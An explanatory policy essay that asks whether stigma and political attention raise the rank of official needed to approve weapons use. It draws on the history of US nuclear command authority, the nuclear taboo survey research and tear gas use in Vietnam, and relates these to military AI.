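# Whether stigma and political attention raise the level of approval needed for military AI

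## How disapproval of a weapon could change who must approve it

Law, policy or orders can determine who may permit a weapon's use, from a junior officer to a head of government. The approval threshold is the lowest rank or office that may give permission, and it rises when the decision moves to someone more senior. Stigma is widespread disapproval of a weapon itself, beyond anger at one misuse of it. Political salience is how much attention voters, legislators, the press and allies give an issue, whichever side they take. The question is whether stigma or salience raises the threshold, and whether a restriction on a military use of artificial intelligence would also raise it. This matters most for autonomous cyber operations, in which software chooses and carries out steps against a computer network without a person approving each one.

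The approval needed to use an American weapon can range from a commander in the field to the president. On 13 April 2017 US forces dropped the Massive Ordnance Air Blast bomb, or MOAB, on an Islamic State target in eastern Afghanistan. A Pentagon spokesman cited by the Concord Monitor (2017) called the strike the first combat use of the bomb, which holds 11 tons of explosives. General John Nicholson, the US commander in Afghanistan, ordered the strike on his own standing authority. Officials told the Associated Press that he had held that authority since before Donald Trump took office and did not ask for the president's approval (*Pentagon didn't need Trump's permission to use 'mother of all bombs'*, South China Morning Post). By contrast, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons and that he needs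 nobody's agreement.

The size of the explosion cannot account for the difference in approval. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear gun that the United States deployed during the Cold War, fired a warhead with a yield of 10 to 20 tons of TNT, roughly the force of the bomb that Nicholson could drop without asking. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of stigma, because a nuclear shell also spreads radiation and may provoke a nuclear reply.

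Intense public attention does not by itself raise the level at which a decision is made. *Officials: There was no need for Trump's approval for MOAB use* (Air Force Times, 2017) reports that the MOAB strike attracted enormous attention, although its aim was fairly mundane by military standards. That attention came after the bomb had fallen, so it did not affect who approved the strike, though it could affect who approves the next one.

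### Four decisions, and three things to measure

People arguing about military approval often treat four decisions as one: to develop a weapon, to field it (issue it to units that could use it), to use it in an operation, and to transfer it to an ally. Different people usually make these decisions, at different times. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make similar distinctions in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, where they describe arms control as restricting the development, testing, production, deployment or use of weapons.

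Disapproval can affect one of these decisions without affecting the others. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons, but states could go on preparing for chemical war. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) traces the protocol's wording to a 1922 treaty clause, which delegates had accepted partly because it would not stop such preparations. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also covered production, possession and transfer. The Pentagon's senior review of certain autonomous weapons controls their development and fielding, but does not require a new approval for each strike. The MOAB had been in Afghanistan since January 2017, and once it was there, a commander's standing authority covered its use.

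The approval threshold also differs from the rate of approval and from actual use. The threshold is high if a minister must approve each request, even if the minister signs them all, while a cautious colonel may refuse most requests despite the lower threshold. If officers know that a request must go to the minister, they may send only the strongest ones, so the rate of approval will rise while the number of operations falls. We can learn little about who could have approved a weapon's use from the fact that it was not used. A total ban is the extreme case, since no officer can approve anything under it and only the government or the legislature can decide whether to lift it.

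### Five routes by which a decision could move up

Disapproval of a weapon could most directly raise the level of approval needed by making officials fear blame. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular acts than winning credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. One strategy he listed was "passing the buck". An officer who expects an outcry has a similar reason to ask a superior first, even when the rules let him decide alone. The level of approval then rises in practice without a change in the written rule.

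But a minister who fears the same outcry may prefer to leave the decision with a general. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found in survey experiments that elected executives who claimed blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. A leader who understands this might accept a decision that subordinates want to pass up. Neither work is about weapons, so at most they show that blame gives officials a motive to move a decision. Whether it moves up or down depends on who can refuse to take it.

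A leader can also write the rule down. In 1948 the US National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that reserved the use of atomic weapons to the chief executive. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, treats it as the first codification of a power that rests largely on policy tradition. Written rules are the easiest evidence to work with because they are dated, so a researcher can check what people were saying about the weapon in the months before. However, a president can usually cancel a rule that a predecessor ordered.

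Legislatures can require notice or withhold money. One pending bill listed by the Congressional Research Service would require the secretary of defense to inform Congress first if a president ordered a nuclear strike and Congress had not declared war. A notice requirement does not change who has the formal power to approve, but a senior official has to sign the notice and answer for it, so the matter still comes before that official. Withholding money takes effect earlier and can prevent a weapon from being developed or fielded, in which case nobody has to approve its use.

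Treaties and allies add conditions from outside the government. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, observe that when states build a norm into international rules, they clarify what counts as a violation and set up procedures for coordinating disapproval and sanctions. The whole government then bears the consequences of a breach, so it has reason to keep the decision with someone able to weigh them. An ally that requires its consent for the use of its bases would have much the same effect, because a field commander is in no position to negotiate with a foreign ministry.

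The last route is a supplier's refusal. This mattered little for nuclear weapons because governments led their development. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that private companies are driving the development of AI. A developer can therefore place usage restrictions on its model, either by contract or in the model itself. A military unit cannot set these restrictions aside. Someone well above the unit, with power over the contract, has to renegotiate it, find another supplier or drop the plan. This raises the level at which the state settles the dispute, but once a minister has settled it, the approval of each operation may go straight back to a commander.

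### What keeps decisions low, or brings them back down

Secrecy weakens several of these routes, because voters cannot blame an official for an operation they have never heard of, and allies cannot object to it. A weapon that leaves a crater is much harder to keep secret than an intrusion into a computer network, which the victim may not notice or may choose not to mention.

When a rule defines a weapon narrowly, a government can often openly reach the same end with something just outside the definition. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned asphyxiating shells, and when Germany began using lethal chlorine in the First World War, it released the gas from cylinders. In a later example from Price and Tannenwald, the US-led coalition used fuel-air explosives in the 1991 Gulf War. Military officials likened these to a small nuclear explosion with a blast several miles wide, but they count as conventional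 weapons. Price and Tannenwald suggest that the nuclear taboo (a stigma so strong that leaders hardly consider using the weapon) may have "permissive effects" for weapons that do comparable damage but are not classed as nuclear.

A waiver is a formal decision to skip a required review or set aside a limit in a particular case, while the rule stays in force. How much a waiver matters depends on who can grant it. If only the minister can sign it, the decision still goes to the minister.

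Urgency is the strongest practical argument for delegation, in which a senior authority gives a subordinate the power to approve certain actions. Predelegation gives that power in advance, for circumstances such as a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this reason. According to most accounts, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which recounts the case, warns that AI could create similar pressure. If conventional war speeds up enough, leaders may fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision, and may make arrangements in advance. However, the article also says that leaders dislike limiting their own options,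 because they want to control how far a conflict escalates.

The need for speed does not always move a decision to a lower level. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate a US president facing incoming missiles would have less than ten minutes to decide. Even members of Congress and analysts who question the president's sole authority accept that he could not consult others in that case. The lack of time has kept other people out of the decision, which has stayed with the president.

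The effect of fear of a rival is harder to predict. In their opinion essay *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) write that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI and that each worries restraint would give the other an advantage. Anyone who holds that view will see an extra layer of approval as a delay that the rival does not face. But the essay's main argument is that fear of catastrophe has repeatedly built support for limits, as it did for nuclear arms control. So a frightened public might want slower or faster approval, depending on whether it fears the weapon or the rival more.

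Attention can even favour low approval thresholds. Shane (2017) reported in *Trump: I'm Giving the Military 'Total Authorization'* that when reporters asked Trump about the MOAB, he replied, "We have given them total authorization," and credited that policy with the military's recent success. A president whose supporters like to see generals act without interference gains by delegating, and gains more when people are watching. The main reason to distinguish attention from stigma is that stigma gives a leader something to fear from using a weapon, whereas attention alone may reward its use.

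### Theories of weapon norms and the realist reply

The main theories of weapon norms are meant to explain whether states use a weapon. They deal much less with which official inside a state decides, so applying them to approval thresholds requires inference.

Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they describe three stages in its spread. First, committed campaigners ("norm entrepreneurs") persuade some states to adopt it. Other states then follow in a cascade, out of pressure to conform, a wish for legitimacy and their leaders' self-esteem. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. The cascade starts at a tipping point, which they say rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Many norms never reach it. In their best-documented example, women's suffrage, twenty states had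 accepted the norm by 1930, more than eighty years after the campaign began, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. A norm also needs the support of states without which its aim would fail, such as the producers of a weapon that campaigners want to ban.

If this account is right, we would expect approval thresholds to rise mostly while a norm is still gaining acceptance. Before the campaign against a weapon takes hold, commanders are not asked to justify using it. Once the norm is fully accepted, nobody proposes using the weapon, so it no longer matters in practice who could permit it. Between these stages, a state can still use the weapon, but ministers have to defend that use in public. This can happen even if the state has not accepted the norm. The United States stayed outside the ban on anti-personnel landmines but kept explaining why it needed them in Korea, and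 Finnemore and Sikkink read those explanations as proof that it recognised the norm.

Richard Price's work on chemical weapons puts more weight on accident. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asked why these weapons, among countless innovations, came to be stigmatized as morally illegitimate. In the history that he and Tannenwald tell, little was inevitable. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells that did not yet exist, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the champions of gas warfare exaggerated the danger, hoping to secure tariffs and save the army's chemical departments, but they frightened the public into wanting a prohibition. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the US secretary of state,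 Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on first use. The treaty never came into force, but its clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

Price does not think that violations refute the taboo. Both sides denied responsibility for the 2013 chemical attack in Syria, and Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, took this as a sign that the norm was holding, since each side expected to lose standing by admitting use. The denials are fair evidence that chemical weapons carry a stigma, but not that the stigma restrains their use.

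Realists, who explain what states do by power and self-interest, argue that states give up only the weapons they have little use for, and that the norm against using them makes no real difference. Price and Tannenwald reply with cases in which gas would have helped. During the Second World War, Americans tested it against the kind of cave and tunnel defences that Japanese troops held on Pacific islands, and even the most cautious assessments found that it would be effective. The United States did not use gas, and Price and Tannenwald believe that Japan could not have deterred it by threatening to respond in kind. Other historians of the war attribute this restraint to fear of retaliation and armies' lack of preparation as well as to abhorrence. Price and Tannenwald accept those factors but argue that armies were unprepared partly because the stigma had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

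The reply refutes the simplest realist claim, that the weapons were useless, but it is less convincing about how much the norm mattered. The authors hold that the other factors became politically important only in the context of the norm, and if that is granted, hardly any evidence could count against their view. They also concede that they did not study weapons that never became taboo, such as the machine gun, which both sides in the First World War might have been glad to see abandoned. The realist position suggests a check for approval thresholds. A government gives up little by sending decisions upward when its commanders do not much want the weapon, so there is far better evidence that stigma matters if the threshold rises for a weapon in demand and stays high when a war makes that weapon more useful.

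They observe that as the norm against nuclear use emerged, the public and the top civilian leaders held it, but the military as an institution did not. Civilian leaders who feel a stigma that their officers do not share have an obvious motive to keep the decision to themselves. That motive weakens if officers come to share the stigma.

### Other reasons for a high threshold

The clearest alternative explanation for a high approval threshold is the risk of escalation, which may account for it without any disapproval. If using a weapon could start or widen a war, the person responsible for the war should decide whether to use it, however the public feels about the weapon. If this explanation is right, the threshold would depend on the target and the adversary. It would be high for a strike on a nuclear power and lower for the same strike on an armed group.

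Legal doubt could also raise the level of approval required. Officers must judge whether an attack is necessary, proportionate and distinguishes combatants from civilians, and they consult their superiors when the answer is unclear. New weapons raise more of these doubts than old ones, so the level of approval required should fall as lawyers settle the recurring questions. The effects of stigma and law are hard to separate, though, because campaigns against a weapon often lead to a treaty, which then creates legal doubt.

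Scarcity can also raise the level of approval needed to use a weapon, because headquarters rations a weapon when only a few copies exist. Price and Tannenwald mention a shortage of bombs among the reasons why the United States did not use nuclear weapons on some early occasions. If scarcity rather than stigma is the cause, the required level of approval should fall as the stock grows.

Protecting intelligence sources matters most for operations in computer networks. An attack can reveal how the attacker got in and expose a source that took years to build. An agency that could lose its access will want a say in the decision, and only an official above both the agency and the military can settle a dispute between them. This would keep the required level of approval high for operations the public never hears about, which neither stigma nor political attention could explain.

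### Five tests

The cases from nuclear weapons to autonomous cyber operations differ in almost every respect, but one can put the same five questions to each.

1. Was there stigma or salience? The evidence has to come from protests, votes, official justifications and denials. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and for good reason: anyone who infers stigma from non-use has assumed the answer.
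2. Did the approval threshold rise? This takes a document or a credible account of who could approve the weapon before and after, for the same kind of decision. Most published approval rules are American, so a "yes" will often hold for one country only.
3. Did the first cause the second? Disapproval should come before the change, and officials should mention it when they explain themselves, preferably in private as well. It also helps if escalation risk, law, supply and intelligence interests stayed much the same in the meantime.
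4. Did behaviour change? A higher signature may mean fewer operations, or the same number with more paperwork, or a switch to a weapon that the rule does not cover.
5. Did it last? A rule that a new president cancels, or that the first hard-pressed war sweeps away, shows that attention can move a decision for a while. A rule that outlives the controversy suggests that something more durable holds it up, which may or may not be the original stigma.

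## Nuclear weapons: presidential control and the tests of the taboo

At first, American presidents did not have sole control of the atomic bomb. On 25 July 1945 General Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, ordered the air force to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities. The order, which the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) reproduces as *Handy to Spaatz*, also authorised further bombs "as soon as made ready". Secretary of War Henry Stimson had approved it, but President Harry Truman signed no order. According to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, on the history website President and the Bomb, General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and wrote the order, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". The United States needed Britain's consent under a 1943 agreement, but nobody had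 to go back to Truman before dropping a second or third bomb.

Truman changed this on 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki. Groves had written to the chief of staff, George Marshall, that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release it on Japan "without express authority from the President". Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, pairs this note with the diary of Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary. Wallace recorded that Truman told his cabinet that day he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was "too horrible", and he did not like killing "all those kids". In about two weeks, approval for using the atomic bomb against Japan had moved from the War Department to the president.

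Truman's stated reason was moral, and he gave it in private, which makes it easier to believe. But he was recoiling from what the bombs had done, and most of the public did not share his reaction. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* notes that the vast majority of Americans approved of the bombing. Japan had also offered that day to surrender on one condition, so Truman had a diplomatic reason to control the use of the next bomb himself as he tried to end the war. The order had no time to change events, because Japan surrendered before the third bomb would have been ready.

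Political pressure played a larger part in the next step. The army backed an atomic energy bill that scientists attacked for giving the military too much power. Congress rejected it and passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the act contains nothing about the use of nuclear weapons, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's launch authority. The act gave the commission custody of the weapons and let the president direct it to deliver them to the armed forces. This gave him control in practice, because the forces could not use weapons they did not have.

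Truman defended that arrangement for the rest of his presidency. In July 1948 he told the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". He never let the military hold more than nine complete weapons, which went to Guam starting in 1951.

Still, nobody had written down who could order the bomb's use. In May 1948 the army secretary, Kenneth Royall, asked for a ruling and mentioned the possibility that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might act on their own initiative. A State Department official replied that the authority could hardly belong to anyone but the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs. President and the Bomb takes this reply as a sign that sole presidential authority was not yet obvious.

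The ruling came that September in NSC-30, the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. It left the decision to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". NSC-30 argued that war was too unpredictable for a fixed policy on use, and it sought to combine political and military responsibility. It also sought to avoid a debate, which would put "a moral question" to Americans too early and might persuade Moscow that Washington would hold back. By contrast, Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, warned that public opinion "might force the use of atomic weapons" against the president's inclination, because Americans would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could save. It is hard to read these papers as a response to stigma, because they treat public opinion mainly as a threat to the president's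 freedom to choose.

Attention did lead Truman to publicize his control. After he spoke at a press conference in November 1950 about possibly using the bomb in Korea, the White House issued a clarification that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atom bomb". No such law existed, and the statement did not change the level of approval required. The remarks alarmed Britain, but in December its prime minister, Clement Attlee, obtained only Truman's stated desire to keep him informed, far less than the consent that the 1943 agreement had required.

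### Locks on the weapons

Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, gradually gave up civilian custody. Newer weapons came sealed, with no separate core for civilians to hold back, and planners wanted them ready for a sudden war. By January 1961 the armed forces held about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons. The president's authority now depended on whether the people holding the weapons waited for his order.

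In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), dated 6 June, John F. Kennedy committed the government to buying "permissive links", or locks, for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether they were for American or allied forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had suggested that such a device might stop a lone "psychotic", meet the legal and political requirements of US control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. On bombs and longer-range missiles, an electromechanical lock would keep the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. The programme had no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that might be deployed far forward. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for its Minuteman intercontinental missiles,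 according to a memorandum catalogued by Rizzuto in *Permissive link for Minuteman*.

Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the numbers that open the lock, including the American officer guarding the weapon. The president therefore chooses the level of approval the lock requires, and he can lower it in a crisis by sending the numbers out. Kennedy and Wiesner were concerned about unauthorised use and the awkward position of American weapons assigned to allies, and neither cited public disapproval.

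### Authority that Eisenhower delegated in secret

When Kennedy ordered the locks, secret instructions already allowed some commanders to use nuclear weapons without reaching him. The National Security Archive, a research group that gets official records declassified, traces these instructions in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Eisenhower asked for a policy in March 1956 and later that year allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air Commands, to cover emergencies too urgent to wait for "a specific decision by the President".

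The instructions let commanders use nuclear weapons without presidential approval only in certain circumstances. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the triggers, which included a missile launch from a submarine against the United States and a major assault by Soviet or Chinese forces on an area occupied by large American forces. The authority ended as soon as the commander could reach the president or his successor. According to a 1964 White House summary obtained by the National Security Archive, a commander whose forces came under attack overseas could strike the attackers, but could strike Soviet territory only if the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower regarded the use of nuclear weapons on military targets far from civilians as "a very much less serious matter". The instructions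 did not clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks on forces abroad, so the European commander could have replied with nuclear weapons if a conventional invasion had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany.

Eisenhower delegated this authority after complaining about the stigma. At a National Security Council meeting in 1953, whose minutes the State Department later published, he and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given the state of world opinion. Disapproval spread during the decade, as grassroots movements and states without nuclear weapons campaigned against them. Eisenhower nonetheless loosened his control over the weapons in these years, which suggests that stigma does not reliably move decisions to higher levels of government.

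Expected disapproval did affect how Eisenhower delegated authority over nuclear weapons, leading him to hide the delegation. In June 1958 Dulles warned that the instructions would leak to allied governments, which might try to restrict nuclear use or even expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven top commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

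Secrecy held even when the subject came up in an election. In 1964 the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about predelegation, and President Lyndon Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had approved updated instructions for it that March. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested making a statement in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Voters and the press were paying attention to who could approve nuclear use, but the approval threshold did not change.

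The stronger objections came from inside the government. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a commander facing Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. In January 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Both men were concerned about escalation, but neither got the instructions withdrawn, and McNamara himself recommended the 1964 version.

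*U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012) shows that, until October 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country had attacked and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson then approved new instructions that allowed a limited response and required a conventional reply to a conventional attack. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old plan, according to meeting notes held by the National Security Archive. The military chiefs at the meeting agreed. Burr connects the change to the nuclear stalemate with Moscow, though he cannot explain why it came so late in Johnson's term. The public knew nothing about the orders, so public pressure cannot have been aimed at them.

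Even then, commanders kept some delegated authority. Research by the analyst Bruce Blair indicates that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s, and sources told the Los Angeles Times in 1998 that elements of it still existed. Truman's principle that authority to use nuclear weapons starts with the president has lasted since 1945, but for much of that time the president was not the only person who could exercise it.

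### A taboo or a fear of escalation

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki, and the usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, called this explanation "either wrong or incomplete" and argued that a norm had also restrained American leaders. Her later book of the same title examines Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, concentrating on occasions when leaders considered using the weapons. North Korea, North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, although the Soviet Union backed the first two.

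Tannenwald sets out simpler explanations. A realist would expect any tradition of non-use to serve the most powerful nuclear states. A rationalist could accept that a norm exists but say that it needs no moral basis, because everyone has a reason to agree not to use weapons that are so destructive and that no defence can stop.

The Korean War provides the best evidence for the taboo, partly because Eisenhower and Dulles disliked it and wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons, yet in private they named opinion as the obstacle. Eisenhower had no strong objection of his own. In 1953 he thought that atomic weapons might be cheaper, "dollar-wise", than conventional ones against an enemy dug into the hills, according to minutes published by the State Department. By his own account, he held back because of the effect on allies. According to other State Department minutes, Winston Churchill opposed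 using the weapons in a renewed war after the truce unless the allies agreed in advance, and Dulles reported that Churchill was convinced American first use would cause worldwide revulsion.

The Joint Chiefs added a sentence to a later report on Korea about the Far East commander's right to protect his forces. In an exchange published by the State Department, Dulles asked whether it would let the commander use atomic weapons "without reference back to Washington". His question shows that officials were watching for any shift of approval authority from Washington to commanders, though fear of a wider war could have prompted it as easily as fear of revulsion.

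The same records contain evidence for the rival explanations. Eisenhower said the allies objected because they expected to be the battleground in an atomic war between the United States and the Soviet Union, so their disapproval was mixed with a fear of escalation. General Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, doubted that the bomb would work well in Korea. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion*, he said recent tests had shown that well dug-in men could be very close to an explosion and escape injury. The American public was not an obstacle either. In November 1951, a majority supported using atomic weapons in Korea, according to Small Wars Journal.

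On two later occasions, it mattered that the decision lay with the president. In the summer of 1958, Eisenhower overruled some commanders and ordered them not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait, as The New York Sun reported from declassified air force documents. Had the commanders held the authority, they might have used it. In 1968, Johnson shut down military planning for tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which had advanced without his full knowledge, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

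Eisenhower stopped his commanders from using nuclear weapons over Taiwan in the same summer that he was revising the instructions that would let them do so without his approval. The two decisions are consistent if he cared about escalation and time. He could be consulted in a limited crisis and wanted to be, but a surprise attack might kill him before he could give an order. Stigma alone would have given him the same reason to keep control in both cases. It better explains the decisions of Truman, who thought the bomb a killer of civilians and suspected his officers of seeing it as an ordinary weapon. The taboo probably helped to prevent nuclear use in Korea, but after Truman the rules on who could approve nuclear use followed the risk of war more closely than disapproval of the weapons.

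### What Americans tell pollsters about nuclear strikes

A taboo in the full sense should hold even when the weapon would work better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this in a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents read a mock news story about a plan to destroy an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria with either conventional or nuclear missiles, and the stated odds of success varied between groups. About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when each option had a 90 per cent chance of working, compared with about half when the conventional strike's chance was 45 per cent. *Atomic Aversion* concluded that the public's aversion to using nuclear weapons was weak and depended largely on military usefulness.

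Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested support for a nuclear strike that was much harder to justify morally. In July 2015 the polling firm YouGov gave a representative sample of Americans a story about a war that Iran had started by attacking a US warship. The president could continue an invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb. When the death toll in the story rose to two million, about 48 per cent still did, and roughly 60 per cent said they would approve if the president used it.

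Another group could choose conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion. Since the number of deaths was the same, the 11-point difference between conventional and nuclear bombing roughly measures the stigma on the nuclear weapon itself. The stigma exists, but it is small compared with respondents' willingness to accept civilian deaths to save American soldiers.

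Later findings are mixed. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, put similar questions to people in Britain, France and Israel and found that the willingness was not unique to Americans. Koch and Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found that support dropped when respondents received vivid information about what nuclear weapons do, which suggests that part of the apparent approval comes from not picturing the result. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, accepts that the surveys have produced an impressive body of evidence but objects to the theory behind them. It argues that researchers lose sight of distinct paths to use or non-use by sorting every motive into "rationalist" or "normative".

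None of these respondents had to justify a decision to Churchill or face a Soviet response, so the results are weak evidence of how a president would decide, but they are relevant to whether voters would object if he let commanders decide. Much of the public seems ready to support using a nuclear weapon when it is expected to save American lives, as Allen predicted in 1948. Public revulsion might therefore not stop a president from handing that decision to a general during a war with heavy American losses.

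### Artificial intelligence and the launch decision

Governments now also have to say whether software may take any part in the decision. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025), describes the growing international consensus as encouraging but nonbinding, and says it remains to be seen whether later administrations will follow through.

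The American commitment was older, dating from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In it, the Pentagon promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* records. Britain, France and the United States made a similar promise at the United Nations that year, without mentioning AI. The State Department put almost the same words into a draft of its political declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

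In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. This statement of policy is milder than a bill that Senator Edward Markey and others introduced in 2023, which would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

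These commitments do not raise the level of approval needed, because they require a human to decide without specifying which human. A decision by any of Eisenhower's commanders would have met that requirement. The American texts are written on the assumption that the president decides, and their purpose is to keep software from acting in his place. States also give up little by making such commitments while nobody wants the capability. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures.

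Military officers have their own reasons to want a person involved. Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. The standard example of what a person can add is from 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, trusted his own judgement and reported a malfunction. His example supports human control as a way to prevent error and accidental war, whether or not the public disapproves of AI.

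Shanahan is more worried about AI influence that no launch rule covers. Intelligence analysts may use a language model for a routine assessment, and their work may feed into the options that reach the president, who would make the final decision himself without knowing that AI had shaped the information. Shanahan therefore wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option.

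## Tear gas and herbicides: a presidential approval rule that followed a public controversy

In August 1960 the National Security Council noted that US forces could use "agents of the riot control type" in military operations without the president's prior approval, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Since 1975 an executive order has required that approval. Between those dates American forces used tear gas and plant-killing chemicals widely in Vietnam, over the objections of foreign governments, scientists and senators. Fear of a wider war may also help explain the approval rule, but less well than it did for nuclear weapons, because police forces use tear gas on crowds.

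### Gas and defoliants in Vietnam

The main gas was CS, which irritates the eyes, nose and throat, usually for a few minutes. Troops used it to force enemy soldiers out of caves, tunnels and bunkers, and to hold off attackers while rescuers reached downed airmen. Herbicides such as Agent Orange stripped the leaves from forests that hid bases and ambushes and destroyed crops.

The president was asked to approve tear gas before any written rule required it. In 1965 General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, asked Washington to reaffirm his authority to use it. Bundy put the request to President Johnson in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, with the support of the secretaries of state and defence. They recommended allowing two tear gases, CS and CN, but not the harsher agents that cause nausea. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador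 to the United Nations, had reservations, so officials held the request back until after his first speech. They planned no announcement in Washington. Bundy expected "some international criticism", although he noted that even The New York Times was on their side. Johnson authorised tear gas for Vietnam. Concern about criticism had delayed the decision, and the officials who feared it took the question to the president, though Bundy thought the answer was common sense.

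Over the next four years, the military's use of tear gas went well beyond what the government had publicly defended, which was a humane way to control riots and spare civilians. The staff of the National Security Council acknowledged this by October 1969, when troops were combining gas with high explosives and other lethal weapons. At a meeting that month, Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, asked whether "humanitarian" use could include saving American soldiers. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, replied that the word usually referred to the victim. The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), also record that he called the humanitarian argument hypocritical.

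Officials disagreed about whether using tear gas was legal. The United States had signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 but had not ratified it. Ronald Spiers of the State Department told the meeting that his department's lawyers considered the use of tear gas in Vietnam illegal. Defense Department lawyers believed that the country could join the Protocol and keep using tear gas. Australia and Thailand had ratified the Protocol and were using tear gas in Vietnam. Kissinger concluded that either the Protocol meant nothing or it did not apply to tear gas.

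### Nixon's 1969 decisions and the first written rule

Nixon settled most of the wider policy on 25 November 1969. He reaffirmed that the United States would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons, extended that promise to incapacitating chemicals, and gave up biological warfare altogether. He also agreed to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

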